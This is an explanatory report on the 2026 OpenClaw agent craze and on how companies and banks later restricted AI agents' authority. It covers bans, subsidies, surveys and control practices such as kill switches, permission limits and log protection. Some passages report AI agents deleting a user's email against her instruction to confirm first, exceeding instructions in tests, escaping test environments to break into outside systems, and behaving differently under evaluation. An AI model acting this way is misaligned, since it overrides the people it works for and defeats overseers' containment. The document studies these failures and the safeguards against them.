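Expertise was not enough protection either. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she posted that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, in posts quoted by The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

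Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it worked well enough that she trusted it. She thought her real inbox might have been too large for it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the job filled the model's context window, the most text it can work with at once, so the agent compressed the earlier text. Compression can drop instructions, including one to ask before acting. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

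Reports of the damage differ. According to Windows Central, Summer Yue lost a large part of her email, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete messages.

Her trial was sensible, but she ran it on a small inbox, and the fault appeared only in a large one. She also relied on an instruction where a permission limit would have been safer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2% of runs. An agent with permission to sort mail but not delete it would have kept her messages even if it lost her instruction. A way to stop the agent from her phone would also have helped.

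### Employers who banned it

The first reported company bans came about two weeks after the Hacker News post. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) cites Korean industry sources who said on February 8 that the internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had recently told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said its ban covered its internal network and work devices and was meant to protect company information. Asia Business Daily reported that some Korean users objected, saying that the agent was useful and that people needed to build and test as much as they could.

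The companies that issued these bans had not adopted OpenClaw, but their employees had been able to start using it without asking. Because the companies had no contract to cancel or plan to defend, the bans differ from the corrections at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank.

Employees and employers could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose each person's agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident on any day. An employee who tries the agent for 30 days has a 97% chance of seeing no accident, and will probably recommend it to colleagues. A company where 500 people use it can expect an accident every two days on average. The employee's experience is evidence that the agent is useful, but it provides very little information about rare accidents.

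The three companies may have banned OpenClaw partly because others had. A security manager who allowed the agent when all competitors had banned it would find it hard to explain a leak, so reputational herding can produce caution as well as haste. Or the companies may have read the same security reports. A ban on work devices doesn't stop an employee from connecting a work account to an agent at home. It also keeps a company from learning which tasks the agent could do safely, unless someone runs a separate trial.

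### China's lobster craze

OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, and Chinese users called running the agent "raising a lobster". Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that demonstrations and tutorials spread quickly on social media. On Friday, March 6, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install the agent on their laptops. Tang (2026) recalls in *Lobster fever spreads among agentic AI users in China* that a colleague's greeting on Monday was "are you raising a lobster?" Someone who hears that question at work learns that others are using the agent, but not whether it has helped them.

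Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw at a customer's home or office. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Beijing programmer whose side business grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had more to gain because they sell the computing that agents run on, and an agent can use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chat. Their free installation was a sales promotion, like Lederle's mailings to doctors, so the crowd outside Tencent is evidence of marketing as well as imitation.

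On March 7, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. The week before, a research center under the city's health commission had run a training session for thousands of people. Yicai Global's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* reported similar support in Wuxi, near Shanghai.

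The Longgang District government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, offered free installation and a subsidy of up to 40% on companies' OpenClaw projects, capped at 2 million yuan a year per company. It also offered startups up to 10 million yuan in equity investment, which Gordon calls a grant. None of its ten measures requires a company to test or limit its agents.

A subsidy like this can make adoption worthwhile even for a company that isn't imitating others. A company should refuse a project that costs 1 million yuan and is expected to bring in 700,000, but a 40% subsidy cuts the cost to 600,000. The money can't explain the rush in early March, though, because the draft was open for comment until April 6 and its starting date was still blank. The announcement may still have encouraged adoption by making OpenClaw look respectable to companies that care what officials think.

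China's industry ministry warned of insecure OpenClaw installations in February but did not ban the agent, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. The cyber emergency team issued its alert on the evening of March 10, four days after the queue at Tencent. On March 11, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw in recent days (carried by The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

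Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the employer's network, while others required only prior approval. Several told staff to report existing installations, which suggests that officials thought some employees had already installed it on their own. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for these details, and the ministry did not immediately reply to its questions. The emergency team's alert was public, as was a separate warning from the central bank about AI in finance. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* cites the *South China Morning Post* for the central bank's warning.

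Chinese authorities still supported some uses of agents. On March 22 the emergency team and an industry association published advice on running OpenClaw more safely, and in early May three national bodies issued guidance that encouraged agents in 19 kinds of use. Futian, another Shenzhen district, deployed its own "Government Lobster" on a government network with existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. For a few days in March, officials responsible for growth and officials responsible for security gave companies conflicting instructions.

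### Cheap to try, expensive to keep

A company had to commit to an ERP system long before it could learn how well the system worked. OpenClaw was free to download, and a user could find out in an afternoon whether it wrote acceptable emails. Low cost makes copying easier, because nobody needs a budget or a manager's signature to join in. But it also helps users correct the mistake of copying, since firms in the cascade model copy one another because each has only weak evidence, and a cheap trial gives each user something better.

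That correction began less than a week after the craze took off. On March 10, Chinese media were reporting a home removal service for 299 yuan, according to City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026). Cao and Jiang's *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* reports that "uninstall OpenClaw" was soon a trending search on Alibaba's secondhand marketplace. Advertisements and searches don't show how many people removed the program. Removing it was also much easier than reversing the consequences of adopting it, since removal does not restore a deleted file or undo a password leak.

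Running the agent cost more than trying it, because users paid for the tokens their agents consumed. Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) cites those costs and difficult installation as the main reasons enthusiasm faded. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that after Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their subscription allowance with OpenClaw, costs doubled for those who had relied on it.

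### Imitation or usefulness?

Imitation explains why people installed OpenClaw better than why they kept using it. People queued for a program that many could not have installed themselves, and some apparently wanted it removed within days. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire an employee for using OpenClaw, while many Chinese companies might fire one for not using it. This is only his impression, and he has a reason to favor it, but an employee who believed it would install the agent regardless of what it could do.

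The craze was also smaller than the photographs suggested. China had 85,000 copies, or about six for every 100,000 people, compared with 14 in the United States. The comparison is rough because such counts can miss agents running behind a firewall. Still, the figures indicate that adoption per person was higher in the United States, the opposite of what someone might have concluded from the queue in Shenzhen. Executives who hear about their rivals mainly through the news can misjudge adoption in the same way.

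The agent was probably also useful to some people. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) warns about agents like it but credits them with "real productivity benefits." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted having OpenClaw sort his morning email among his biggest "magic" moments with AI. His praise is weaker evidence than that of the agency, which had nothing to sell, because OpenAI had hired Steinberger and was building a replacement.

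The simplest explanation for why so many people left OpenClaw's default settings alone is that the program came with broad permissions and restricting them took skill. Its usefulness does not explain this, and imitation explains it only in part. A demonstration video shows an agent booking a restaurant and leaves out the permissions it was given, but a beginner who had never heard of anyone else using OpenClaw would have found the same settings.

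### Where OpenClaw stands in late 2026

Public interest in OpenClaw collapsed well before downloads did. Google searches peaked in March, plunged in April and were close to zero by July, according to iFeng's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026). Weekly downloads had passed 1.5 million in mid-March, but Huxiu reports that by the end of August they had returned to their pre-craze level, and a rival, Hermes Agent, was gaining about 11 times as many GitHub stars a week.

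Downloads fell more sharply than the number of users. Steinberger's team had been releasing about three stable versions a week, then released none for nearly seven weeks. If 100,000 people download every version, three versions a week produce 300,000 downloads, and a pause produces none, even if all 100,000 still use the program. iFeng points out that AI companies now offer their own agents, which are often easier to use, so many of the users who left probably switched to other agents. The end of the OpenClaw craze is therefore weak evidence that people gave up on agents.

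Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, which had 933 contributors, came out at the end of August with a simpler installation and changes to memory and security. By September, the United States had more copies than China. The project was still issuing updates in October, as the release page for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) shows.

Companies that want such an agent now have more careful ways to get one. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that Nvidia and several startups began preparing safer versions for businesses. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies the Singapore regulator's framework for agents to OpenClaw. Version 2.0 made the program easier to install for people with little technical knowledge, but it still did not turn on its sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, by default, so they had to find that setting themselves.

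## How firms cut agents' authority after the incidents of summer 2026

OpenClaw's users were mostly amateurs running agents with weak default settings, but from July 2026 the companies that build AI models reported losing control of agents in their own tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the disclosures that followed. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered other organizations' systems in three separate incidents, one of which had gone unnoticed for months. On August 5, Meta reported a break-in by one of its models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported misconduct by an Anthropic model during its testing. Reports followed within days that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had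 also escaped a test environment.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents misbehave, because none of these agents was working for a customer. OpenAI's models, for example, were attempting a cybersecurity exercise, which a refund agent never has to do. The incidents are stronger evidence about safeguards, because even the companies that know the models best had trouble containing them. *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026), published two days after OpenAI's disclosure, presented the breach as a warning to banks that use agents, although it had not directly affected the financial industry.

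Limiting what an agent can reach helps with any model, but switching models would have been a poor response to the incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that entered Hugging Face, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests of everyday tasks, a setup with GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unauthorized actions. A firm that dropped it because of the news could have ended up with an agent that took unauthorized actions more often.

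### Advice that firms already had

Firms that wanted to limit their agents could follow guidance published almost three months before OpenAI's disclosure. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), mainly advises never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive. The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task is needed at all before automating it.

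In one example, a company creates a dangerous agent without making any single reckless decision. To save time, it gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually start relying on the purchasing agent's work. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent then gains the agent's access and can approve payments. The company takes longer to notice because the activity in its records looks like a trusted agent doing its usual job.

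The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and passwords or keys that expire when the job is done. They say a company should expand an agent's authority in stages and reduce it if the agent fails. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and a person should approve any action with serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. Agents should not be able to alter the logs of their actions.

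Much of this advice assumes that testing will miss some problems. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that existing tests reproduce only part of the conditions in which companies use agents. Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox missed a problem for the second reason. The agencies conclude that firms should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

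Few firms could follow all of the guidance. It contains dozens of practices, from keeping a list of agents to requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action, and sets no minimum for a small company. The restriction to low-risk tasks would also rule out many of the uses that make agents attractive. A company could easily adopt the document as its official policy and ignore most of it. The agencies also recommend a more practical approach, which is to classify each action by its likely harm and how easily it can be reversed, as Dayos did with its IT tickets.

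### What regulators ask for

US bank regulators were asking for evidence of controls on AI before the summer. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June that they were pressing banks about governance, AI's access to data, and risks from outside suppliers. According to The Daily Record (2026), they were relying on existing rules for risk management, suppliers and consumer protection, and had not written new ones for AI. Banks had to show what limited an AI system's behavior and access to data. The regulators were also interested in human oversight and "kill switches", which shut a system down in an emergency.

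Many banks would have struggled to satisfy them. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* explains why this matters more for agents than for older AI. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that an ordinary model may make a bad prediction, while an agent may take a bad action and then "a thousand more in 20 seconds before anyone notices". He compared this to the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 accidentally reactivated an old program that made millions of mistaken trades. That program had no AI in it, so the need for an automatic brake predates AI agents.

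Insurers also have reason to ask about controls, because they pay when a control fails. In the refund example, the worst case could be $10,000 or $12 million, depending on the agent's limit and the date of the first review. To set a sensible price, an insurer would need to know the agent's limits and see evidence that the shop enforced them, not just know whether the shop used AI. If premiums depended on these controls, the shop would benefit even from safeguards that customers and investors never see.

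### Banks restrict their own agents

After the incidents, several large and mid-sized US banks tightened controls on agents they had built themselves, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Several had set up internal teams to examine their systems. Most of the measures they then took resemble advice in the joint guidance or in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2025).

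| What banks are doing | Reuters' sources | Similar earlier advice |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting agents' access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four | Joint guidance: isolate agents to contain failures |
| Restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities | Two | Joint guidance: the minimum access a task needs |
| Keeping test systems apart from daily banking | Two | Joint guidance: test agents in isolation first |
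| Limiting how long agents can work | One | ABA Banking Journal: caps to prevent runaway agents |
| Keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach | One | Joint guidance: no power to alter logs |
| Preparing to operate if an agent has to be shut down | One | Joint guidance: plans for failure and recovery |

Reuters did not name its sources or say how many banks acted, and its evidence for half of these measures is one person's account. Its report shows that some banks acted, but not that the whole industry did. One source also said that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the newest models. These precautions were already known, so the incidents may have done more to make them urgent than to show that they were needed. The regulators' questions in June could also have made them urgent.

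A limit on working time helps against an agent that slowly drifts from its task, but not against one that makes mistakes quickly. Meghji's hypothetical agent takes 50 actions a second, so a ten-minute limit would still allow 30,000 of them. A cap on the number or value of actions would contain the damage better. Planning to work without the agent also matters, because a bank that can't operate without it will hesitate to shut it down.

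### Agents in customers' accounts

Banks also restricted their customers' agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Customers had been giving agents their usernames and passwords, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, also attributed the restrictions to security concerns.

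Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, but some banks had seen agents contact call centers or do things the customer did not appear to have requested. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so some of these agents may only have been following instructions. A ban is also hard to enforce, because an agent with a customer's password can look like the customer.

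Mills reports that most banks have allowed agents read-only access, which they already give to budgeting programs such as Quicken, or are moving toward it. Banks are also preparing for failures with "day after" plans to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access to them.

A bank has a reason to block outside agents when its rivals do, even if it learns nothing from their decisions. If four large banks block these agents and a fifth does not, customers who want to use agents may move to the fifth, and so may criminals who use agents for fraud. The fifth bank then faces more risk than before. Several banks could therefore impose similar restrictions within weeks of each other without any of them treating the others' decisions as evidence.

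### VentureBeat's drop from 75% to 56%

Outside banking, the main evidence of a sudden change comes from surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organizations using autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live systems go ahead with automated tests but no human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The share fell to 56% in August.

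In the August survey, 16% of the 140 respondents worked at organizations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. If July's figure came from a similar number, and both groups were random samples, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of about 12 points, making it too large to attribute to chance.

But the samples were not random. Different people answered each month, and all of them were VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part. The share fell from 88% to 61% among respondents with the final say over buying AI, and the published figures imply that it fell from about 65% to 50% among everyone else. These buyers made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. They were the more permissive group in both months, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure slightly, not lowered it.

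Other changes in the surveys are suspiciously large, probably because VentureBeat reached somewhat different kinds of companies each month. Use of OpenAI's tools for evaluating agents rose from 31% to 59% between July and August, and companies rarely adopt a product that fast. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organizations that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, although agents that passed them kept failing customers about as often as before.

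The July figure may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* gives the June figure as 66%, and VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June survey had 157 respondents. If the 66% counted only organizations with agents, the figure fell ten points from June to August, which could be due to chance. If it counted all respondents, the matching August figure is 47%, and the fall was again 19 points.

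Even if the drop is real, companies may not have taken authority away from agents. August's 56% combines 32% that already allowed some unreviewed changes with 24% that were preparing to. A company that gives up a plan to remove human review lowers the total without changing what its agents can do. The share of organizations with agents that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%, but that figure is also about plans. Judging by the surveys, some companies probably became more cautious in August, but the surveys are a poor guide to how many, and Plumb notes that they do not establish the cause.

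### Caution before July, and expansion after it

Many companies had never given agents much authority. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised uses or less important processes. The survey's sponsors, an automation company and Amazon's cloud division, had no obvious reason to exaggerate customers' doubts.

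Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes companies restricting what agents can do, which systems they can access and when a person has to step in. It cites an earlier 2026 study of 500 companies by the IT services firm Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% of the companies said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based work, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

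In March, Rice (2026) wrote in *Analyst Take*, for the research firm Gartner, that technology chiefs were tiring of the fear of missing out and were pausing new AI ideas until their existing projects delivered results. This is one analyst's impression of his clients, but if he was right, imitation pressure was weakening months before the incidents.

Companies kept using agents after July. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, quotes technology and security specialists who thought the incident had changed how people talked about agents without reducing enthusiasm for them. Several worked for security vendors, which benefit if customers buy both agents and protection. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), published in August, found that 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous, under human oversight,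 within four years.

Some of the more ambitious projects leave the decision to a person. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents that run engineering simulations for planning Duke Energy's electrical grid, while engineers review the results and decide what to do. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents to help prepare credit reports, but its staff are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from suppliers or the companies themselves.

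An invented example shows why a company might keep an agent but cut its authority. Suppose an agent saves a company $600,000 a year if it can act alone, and $500,000 if staff must approve its important actions. A serious accident would cost $5 million without approvals and $50,000 with them.

| Yearly chance of a serious accident | Expected gain, acting alone | Expected gain, with approvals |
|---|---|---|
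| 1% | $550,000 | $499,500 |
| 4% | $400,000 | $498,000 |

The company should require approvals once it thinks the chance of an accident is above about 2%, but it should keep the agent, which is still worth almost $500,000 a year. News that raises its estimate from 1% to 4% is therefore a reason to require approvals but hardly affects whether the company should have an agent. The incidents are thus a poor test of whether firms were right to adopt agents.

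### Did bad news break a cascade, or did firms copy new controls?

In the cascade model, one credible piece of bad news can lead firms to rely on their own evidence again. Their choices should then vary more, because their tasks and trial results differ. If firms instead copied each other's safeguards, their choices should have become more alike, even where their agents do different work.

Of the 140 respondents to VentureBeat's August survey, 27% worked at organizations that already let some low-risk agents change live systems without human review, 20% at organizations preparing to allow this, and 35% at organizations that had ruled it out for the foreseeable future. This variation is more consistent with firms making their own judgments than with firms rushing to copy one set of controls, although the question covered only one kind of permission.

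However, firms' own experience did not necessarily make them careful. In July, VentureBeat found that companies whose agents had passed a test and then failed in use were the most likely to remove human review. These companies may have been the heaviest users, with more chances to fail and more to gain from automation. Trust grew mainly among companies that had not yet had a failure that affected customers. A company may have avoided such failures through care or luck, so news of other companies' failures may have corrected the confidence it had gained from its own trials.

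The idea of a broken cascade also assumes that most firms had copied each other in giving agents wide authority, but surveys from before July suggest that many had not. At the firms that had, the news gave managers a reason to reconsider. Because it reached them all at once, they could have tightened their controls at the same time without copying each other.

The banks' measures look more like copying because they are so similar, though banks also share regulators, guidance and many of the same risks, any of which could explain the similarity. The internal teams are modest evidence against pure copying, since a bank that only wanted to match its rivals' controls would have less need to examine its own systems.

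Managers' concern for their reputations could still lead more firms to adopt safeguards. Before the summer, a bank manager whose agent failed without a tested kill switch could point out that most other banks lacked one too. That excuse gets weaker as more banks adopt them. The 72% figure may have slowed adoption, because banks without a kill switch learned from it that they were in the majority.

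An experiment like the Bank of Italy's could measure the effect by telling firms what share of their peers had tested an emergency shutdown in the past year. Researchers could later check which firms had run such a test and whether they had adapted the control to their own work. For example, a one-hour limit that a bank copies from its peers may interrupt a three-hour overnight job. If staff respond by removing the limit from every agent, the bank's written policy may still include a control that it no longer applies.

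### How to tell whether the controls are real

A policy, a budget or a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a control affects daily work. Decoupling is easy to miss because a working safeguard often has no visible effect. A month without blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that someone had turned off the blocking.

A company can find out whether a control works by regularly asking an agent, in a safe copy of the company's systems, to do something that the agent's permissions should prevent. If the control works in 20 out of 20 tests, it could still plausibly fail up to 14% of the time. After 100 successes in a row, that falls to about 3%. The company should also repeat the tests after every change of model or software, since earlier successes are weak evidence about a different setup.

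Shared credentials are another sign that controls on agents are mostly ineffective in practice. A VentureBeat headline linked from Plumb's article reports that 22 of 37 companies that enforced permissions for agents still had agents sharing credentials. The sample is tiny, but the 22 companies reported both practices themselves. When agents share a password, the company may be unable to tell which one made a payment, and it can't cancel one agent's access without cutting off the others.

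In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, JPMorgan Chase said that, depending on how an agent is used, a firm may need records of which person, program or other agent started, approved, configured or supervised it, and which decisions authorized its actions. A regulator could pick ten payments at random and ask a bank to trace each one, which would reveal more than asking whether the bank keeps logs.

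Records of human approval need the same scrutiny. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests deserve refusal. A careful reviewer of 400 requests would have a 98% chance of finding at least one to refuse, so a reviewer who has approved all 400 is probably not reading them closely, especially if each decision took only a few seconds. An outsider should also ask how many exceptions managers have granted and whether those exceptions expire, since nearly half of the executives in EY's September survey admitted that their companies had bypassed governance.

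The backup plans that Reuters describes are among the easiest measures to check. A bank can switch an agent off without warning, time how long it takes to stop, and have staff do the work for a day. At Meghji's pace, an agent that takes five minutes to stop can complete 15,000 more actions. If the staff can't do the work because the people who knew how have left, the bank has the same problem Commonwealth Bank would have had if its voice bot had failed after the job cuts.
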